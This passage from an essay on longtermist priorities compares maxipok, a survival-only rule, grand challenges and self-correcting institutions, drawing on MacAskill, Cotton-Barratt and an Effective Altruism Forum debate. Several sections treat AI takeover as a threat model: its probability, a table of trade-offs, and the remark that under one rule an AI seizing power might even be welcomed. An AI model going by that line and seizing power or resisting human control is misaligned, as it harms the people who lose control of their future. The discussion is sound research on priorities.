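The expected loss also depends on what would have happened without the coup. If some equally bad ruler would have had a 4% chance of permanent rule anyway, the coup adds only two percentage points, and the expected loss falls to 1%. A dictator is also much less likely to use AGI to take permanent control if the country's engineers are far from building it.

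On this view, whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic could matter for the whole future, even if no present constitution survives the century. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possible outcomes) in the future's value. He expects most of this reduction to come from events other than extinction and AI takeover. He says he isn't confident that the events will occur.

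### Why scepticism supports survival and not maxipok

Persistence scepticism leaves extinction as the only event with lasting effects. This gives maxipok less support than it may seem to, because many existential catastrophes don't involve extinction. If global dictatorships always fall in the end, for example, none can be a permanent catastrophe, and preventing one does no more for the distant future than any other political reform.

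MacAskill and Assadi therefore argue that scepticism supports a narrower rule, which they call Max-PS, of maximising the probability that the civilisation humans began survives. People who follow this rule would still work to prevent anything that might end civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic that killed everyone.

Followers of Max-PS would have much less reason to work on AI alignment, which Ord ranks as the highest priority. An AI that seized power, or even killed every human, would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Because that civilisation would have begun with humans, it would count as survival under Max-PS. Suppose a takeover has a 5% chance of leaving no civilisation. Lowering the risk of takeover by ten percentage points would raise the chance that civilisation survives by only half a percentage point. If AI systems were better than people at avoiding later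 disasters, followers of Max-PS might even have a reason to welcome a takeover.

Most people who fear AI takeover think the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. They may well be right, but their claim is about the *quality* of civilisation millions of years from now, which the sceptic says we can't predictably affect. MacAskill asks why we could compare a civilisation run by people with one run by AI systems, but not a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. A sceptic might answer that all human civilisations will end up more like each other than like an AI civilisation. This is coherent, but it needs an argument that human societies converge, and the case for convergence is far from secure.

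Scepticism even weakens the case for preventing extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, the chance that another species on Earth would build a civilisation is better than even. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, it would stay empty in only about a quarter of cases. If we can't predict whether the replacements would be better or worse than us, preventing human extinction is worth roughly 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us.

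To defend maxipok itself, a sceptic would have to argue that drastic losses can last indefinitely but slight ones can't. Neither mechanism of lock-in supports this. An AGI could enforce a mildly unfair constitution as easily as a brutal one, and a group that made fairly good use of its star system could defend it as well as a group that wasted it. The milder flaw might last longer, because fewer people would have a reason to try to end it.

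## Which rule guides choices better in practice?

Drivers learn to stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. Sometimes this is more room than they need, and on ice it is too little, but nobody would call the two-second rule false. It is a good rule if people who follow it crash less than people who follow another rule or none.

Cotton-Barratt thinks we should judge maxipok in the same way, by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules that the same people might have used. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so Cotton-Barratt considers it a "type error" to write, as MacAskill and Assadi do, about what follows if maxipok is false. But the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt maxipok as their guide, which he calls *strong maxipok*, could be false. He has argued against it, even though he roughly accepts Dichotomy, because he thinks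 other rules of thumb may work better.

### Better actions that nobody can find

A proof that better actions exist is not much use to someone who can't identify them. Suppose a donor who follows maxipok can reliably fund work worth 80 units. One project to improve surviving futures would be worth 200, but it looks just like many others that would achieve nothing. She should try to fund it only if she has more than a 40% chance of picking the right one. If a wrong choice would instead do 50 units of harm, she needs more than a 52% chance.

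This is a good defence of maxipok, but we have to weigh a rule's mistakes by their size rather than count how often it gives good answers. A government might follow maxipok in 100 decisions and make the future 0.01% better in 99 of them. In the other, it might support the strong world government from MacAskill and Assadi's example, which loses 4% of the future's value. It would have chosen well 99% of the time but made the future about 3% worse overall. The largest mistakes will tend to come in the rare decisions that nobody can reverse.

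The best rule also depends on who is using it. An official who decides which laboratories may handle dangerous viruses would gain little from comparing the value of different futures in which humanity survives. A diplomat drafting a treaty on the ownership of asteroids would get almost no guidance from maxipok unless some version of the treaty made war more likely.

### What rival states can agree on

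Rivals may also find it easier to agree on maxipok. The governments of the United States, China and Russia could agree not to do things that might kill everyone, since they would die too. They are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them. One critic of MacAskill and Assadi's proposal fears that giving up maxipok would therefore lead towards "pivotal acts", an AI safety term for drastic steps by which one group changes the course of history without everyone else's consent.

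Suppose two powers each value a future run on their own principles at 1, a future run on their rival's at 0.2, and extinction at 0. Both gain if the risk of extinction falls. In a dispute over whose principles should govern everything, each gains only what the other loses. But if they fight for control on equal terms, and the fight destroys a fifth of everything worth having, each can expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If they divide the resources equally instead, each gets 0.6. Agreements to share power or postpone a decision can therefore benefit both sides without settling whose principles are right.

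The argument also supports a narrower rule than maxipok, which is to prevent extinction, because rivals can agree on that goal most easily. Maxipok also counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, and each power may think its rival's permanent victory would be one. If each valued the other's victory at 0.02 instead of 0.2, maxipok would give both a reason to take large risks to prevent it.

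In an online discussion with MacAskill, one participant described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with certain values, though he admitted this was cynical and oversimplified. He suggested working on changes that would not shift power until the distant future. Most powerful people want power now, so they would have less reason to resist them.

### What followers of maxipok would overlook

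MacAskill and Assadi conclude in *Beyond Existential Risk* that maxipok can lead to suboptimal decisions and even harmful ones. Supporting the strong world government would be a harmful decision. Merely suboptimal decisions are probably far more common, and the people who make them may never notice.

For example, a health agency might have two plans for detecting new pathogens. The first lowers the risk of extinction by 0.50 percentage points, but it gives one office permanent access to everyone's medical and travel records, which makes surviving futures 0.2% worse in expectation. The second lowers the risk by 0.45 points and doesn't have this drawback. An agency following maxipok would choose the first plan, which adds 0.05 points to the chance of survival compared with the second but loses about 0.2% of the future's value. Unlike the world government, the first plan is still better than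 doing nothing, so the mistake is easy to miss. The agency would also have no reason to estimate the 0.2% loss.

Because followers of maxipok treat every outcome short of catastrophe as OK, they have little reason to study how those outcomes differ. If everyone who cared about the distant future followed the rule, few would study who should own other star systems. The lack of progress on that question might then look like evidence that progress was impossible.

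### Tractability and the risk of pushing the wrong way

According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls tractability "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective", but he thinks neglectedness outweighs it. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, he calculates, Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. He doesn't think they will spend that much, but he expects them to act on some of this willingness as the dangers become clearer. By contrast, hardly anyone has a similar desire to see distant galaxies put to their best use.

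Others in the discussion doubted the $1 trillion figure. Officials use the $10 million figure to compare small safety measures, and even then inconsistently, since governments spend far more per life saved on air safety than on preventing disease. Still, MacAskill's argument depends only on the weaker claim that far more people want to avoid dying than want to improve the far future, which is hard to deny.

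He also points out that work on AI takeover once seemed hopelessly speculative, and that he was sceptical of it himself. Almost the only places to do it were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group in California. After years of research, dozens of organisations now work on the problem. This is encouraging, but the example is biased, because we hear much less about speculative fields that stayed speculative. Researchers on AI takeover can also run experiments on real AI systems, which isn't possible for proposals such as a constitution for a galaxy.

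It may also be hard to tell whether an intervention helps or harms. If a reform has a 60% chance of making the future 1% better and a 40% chance of making it 1% worse, the expected gain is only 0.2%. With a 51% chance of success, the expected gain falls to 0.02%. The odds could easily be this close to even for permanent voting rights for digital minds, which might prevent an enormous injustice or hand control of every election to whoever can make the most copies.

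For a related reason, Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, is uncomfortable doing much more than making sure there is a future. Visions of the future that he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Kenneth Diao replied that this argument is self-defeating, because if people's ideas of a good future are usually wrong, the future they make may be bad, and we have less reason to secure it.

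Work on survival can also make things worse. Charlie Harrison wrote in the same thread that the expected value of the future could be really bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. Another participant, zdgroff, thought the value of survival was positive "but not robustly so", and that improving the future was more robustly good if anybody could do it. Whether ignorance favours maxipok therefore depends on what we know least about. People who are confident that the future will be good, but have no idea how to improve it, should work on survival. People who doubt that it will be good, and can name some reforms that would clearly help, have a reason to start with those reforms.

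### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate of March 2025

These remarks come from *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Participants voted on whether it was better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction or increasing the value of futures where we survive. The organisers asked them to consider where the next talented person or funder would do the most good.

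Tractability was the main reason people gave for prioritizing work to prevent extinction. Buck, a participant, thought increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Mjreard accepted that going from 0% to 1% of the possible value matters no more than going from 98% to 99%. But he thought extinction was one of the few events, perhaps the only one, with lasting effects.

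Derek Shiller argued on the other side that everybody has a reason to worry about extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. OllieBase objected that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction. Shiller answered that most of these movements assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and few have plans for a time when human-level AI is common.

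Several participants disliked the question. Peter Wildeford pointed out that killing literally everyone is very hard, and that much policy work on global catastrophes also deals with many other outcomes. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva complained that few interventions clearly belong on one side or the other. He also worried that publicly weighing extinction prevention against other goods would alienate potential allies.

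The forum's round-up, *Best of*, charted the final vote, but people had not all voted on the same question. The organisers defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and then spread through space would not count. William Kiely thought this was so far from the ordinary meaning that he ignored it and voted in favour of work on extinction. Cotton-Barratt followed the definition, concluded that reducing the risk from AI was almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, and voted the other way. Two people who both thought AI was the greatest danger could therefore vote at opposite ends of the scale.

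Tremlett suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction if the AI had no morally valuable experiences. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who disagreed about ethics would then disagree about what counted as extinction. One participant voted and wrote only "I genuinely have no idea", which another participant called the most honest answer.

### If AI takeover is very likely

A list of ten challenges may look absurd to someone who expects the first, AI takeover, to make the other nine irrelevant. One critic of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of takeover at about 90% if anybody builds superintelligence. He argues that nobody has shown that people can control such a system even in principle, and that questions about space law or digital rights arise only if people stay in charge. He thinks the only real solution is a global ban on building superintelligence until researchers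 know how to make it safe.

Moorhouse answered that a car crash on the way to the church would ruin a wedding, but no couple spends the whole wedding budget on car safety. The critic thought this comparison assumed the danger was small. He preferred to imagine one of the couple about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list expected to be a death trap.

The disagreement depends mostly on the probability of a takeover, p. If the future is worth nothing after a takeover, removing a hundredth of that risk gains 0.01 × p of the value of a future in which people keep control. Making the futures in which people keep control a hundredth better gains 0.01 × (1 − p) of that value. The table compares the two gains.

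| Chance of takeover | Gain from removing a hundredth of the risk | Gain from making the other futures a hundredth better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 60% | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.001 |

If both steps are equally hard, work on takeover is nine times as valuable as the alternative when the probability is 90%, and one-ninth as valuable when it is 10%. So even someone who agrees with the critic about the probability might work on another challenge if progress there were more than nine times as easy.

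The critic replies that only a ban can work, and that other research is useless if the ban fails. But some of that research would make a ban or a slower race easier to achieve. MacAskill notes that if countries could guarantee to share power after one of them builds superintelligence, they would have less reason to race and cut corners on safety. The critic also accepts that the other challenges become relevant once superintelligence can be built safely. If he is right about the probability, a large majority of people should work on preventing takeover, but he would need a probability well above 90% to show that nobody should work on anything else.

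### Leaving the other challenges to superintelligence

Optimists about alignment have their own reason to put survival first. If people build a superintelligence that shares their goals, it can presumably work out how to divide space or which digital minds have feelings. On this view, we only need to survive until then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two reasons why others cannot, and both are easy to turn into tests:

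- Will aligned superintelligence arrive before the challenge does? An engineered pandemic could come first.
- Will the solution still be available by then? An agreement to share power, for example, is possible only before somebody has won. Slow institutions also need time to reform before events speed up.

A third test follows from their advice that helpful AI should be usable and that key decision-makers should use it. A president with a brilliant AI adviser may never ask it to evaluate his plans for the constitution.

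The question of how many people there should be in the distant future passes all three tests. Nobody needs the answer this century, it will be no harder to act on later, and many different people could ask for advice about it. The legal status of digital minds probably fails the first test, because companies may create billions of these minds before anyone has an AI adviser good enough to tell what they feel.

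Some early work on a question may be useful even when superintelligence could answer it better than we can. In a simple case, there is a 20% chance that somebody makes a bad decision permanent before superintelligence arrives. If the decision is still open by then, AI advisers will get it right 90% of the time. The chance of a good result is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Research on the answer itself might raise the 90% to 92%, for a total of about 74%, while halving the chance of an early mistake would raise the total to 81%. The best early work on such a question may therefore be to stop anyone from settling it too soon.

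### Institutions that can correct themselves

People who don't know what the best future looks like could try to leave the decision to a society that is good at finding out. In his 2013 reply to Beckstead, Bostrom called a civilisation we could trust to handle moral uncertainty well "a promising convergence point for action". He treated aiming for such a civilisation as a refinement of his view, but it can also serve as a separate rule.

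Cotton-Barratt, who has worked out the idea in more detail, thinks that if the future turns out to be great, it will almost certainly be because some good process of reflection steered it there. He suggests that we can rarely make specific plans more than about 20 years ahead and can hardly predict anything beyond 1,000 years. To influence what happens after that, we must move the world towards or away from a state that lasts by itself. Extinction is such a state, and he sees this as the basis for maxipok.

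A society that reflects well might be another, because it would want its successors to make decisions at least as well as it did and so would take care to pass on its good habits. He calls this "good reflective governance" and recommends making it more likely as well as reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt warns against trying to set up good reflective governance soon, because nobody knows what it requires. A dictator might reflect carefully for centuries and still miss what is valuable, and so might an AI that cared only about making paperclips. He worries more about leaving out something essential than about including something unnecessary, which good reflection could later discard. For now he would encourage honesty, cooperation and truth-seeking across society, build tools that support them, and study what such governance might involve. He is fairly sceptical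 of other attempts to make permanent improvements, because most stable arrangements would prevent people from reconsidering them.

MacAskill's version is *viatopia*, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody knows yet what that future looks like. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know which way to go. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which has a bad record because each generation's ideal society tends to look terrible to later ones. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to choose between problems when many arrive at once. For example, it doesn't settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to make better decisions.

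His provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts with things that are useful whatever people want, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time.

Without this list, viatopia would be open to Bostrom's complaint about sterile principles, since "get on track for the best future" is close to "do what is best". The list gives viatopia content, but two of its items conflict. MacAskill wants to keep options open but also wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. A constitution can do some of both by making ordinary laws easy to change and protecting the rules for changing them. But people will find it very hard to correct a mistake in those protected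 rules.

A reader of the essay suggested that markets might be the best path to viatopia, because economists have proved that ideal markets are efficient. But the proofs take the starting distribution of wealth as given, and a digital mind that owns nothing cannot pay anyone to stop mistreating it.

Good reflection also has to influence what people do. One commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's work thinks that the value of a surviving future depends mainly on whether thorough reflection takes place and on what share of resources people use as it recommends. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such reflection, and people would then use 40% of their resources as it recommends. If it identifies the best uses and all other uses are worthless, the expected result is 20% of the best possible value. Raising the chance by ten percentage points would add four points of value, while raising the share by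 ten would add five. Work on improving moral debate could therefore achieve less than a treaty that gave the debate's conclusions some effect.

### Four decisions under three rules

The table compares what someone would do about four problems under maxipok, the grand-challenges approach, and a rule of aiming for institutions that can reflect and correct themselves.

| Decision | Maxipok | Grand challenges | Reflective institutions |
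|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defence | Top priority, especially against pathogens that could kill everyone | High priority, including some pandemics that civilisation would survive | High priority, but without permanent emergency powers |
| AI alignment | Top priority | High priority, including which values AI systems have | High priority, with systems that people can correct |
| Claims on space resources | Low priority unless claims could cause a catastrophe | High priority | Postpone permanent claims |
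| Legal status of digital minds | Low priority unless it affects takeover or could ruin the future | High priority | Temporary protections with regular reviews |

All three rules favour stockpiling protective equipment and improving the air in public buildings. These measures could prevent extinction, would help in ordinary outbreaks, and don't commit later generations to anything. The rules differ on pandemics that would kill many people but leave civilisation able to recover. Under maxipok, such a pandemic matters mostly because it might lead to something worse. MacAskill lists preventing disasters short of extinction among the ways to improve the future, and a pandemic that ruined the more democratic great powers might change who set the world's laws and institutions afterwards.

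They also agree about most technical work on alignment, because a takeover could destroy people's prospects and their ability to correct mistakes. They disagree once researchers can make an AI system follow instructions and somebody has to decide whose instructions it follows. A follower of maxipok should be satisfied with any arrangement that avoids catastrophe. Under the grand-challenges approach, it also matters whether the arrangement is somewhat unfair. Someone who wants reflective institutions would worry most about a system that obeyed its first instructions perfectly and for ever.

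The rules differ most over space. If two powers were about to fight over the asteroids, followers of all three would favour a temporary ban on claims. If the powers had instead peacefully agreed to divide everything between themselves and leave the rest of the world with nothing, a follower of maxipok might see no problem, as long as both would use their shares reasonably well. Followers of the grand-challenges approach would compare this division with the alternatives and might accept a permanent one if it were good enough. Followers of the reflective rule would ask for the agreement to have an expiry date.

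With digital minds, it can help to decide on each right separately. A ban on cruelty is fairly easy to repeal if researchers later find that they feel nothing, but a right to vote is much harder to take back because the new voters can vote to keep it. People who want reflective institutions could therefore support the ban now and leave voting until later. This plan also looks sensible under the grand-challenges approach, unless the delay would let an unjust system become permanent. A follower of maxipok would support the ban if it gave AI systems less reason to seize power, or if cruelty on a vast scale would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

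It therefore hardly matters which rule is best for a virologist choosing a career, but it matters more for a constitutional lawyer. Under maxipok, she would probably work on laws that force AI companies to prevent takeovers. Under the grand-challenges approach, she might draft property rules for space or a charter of rights for digital minds. If she wanted reflective institutions, she would spend more time on the clauses that let people change those rules.
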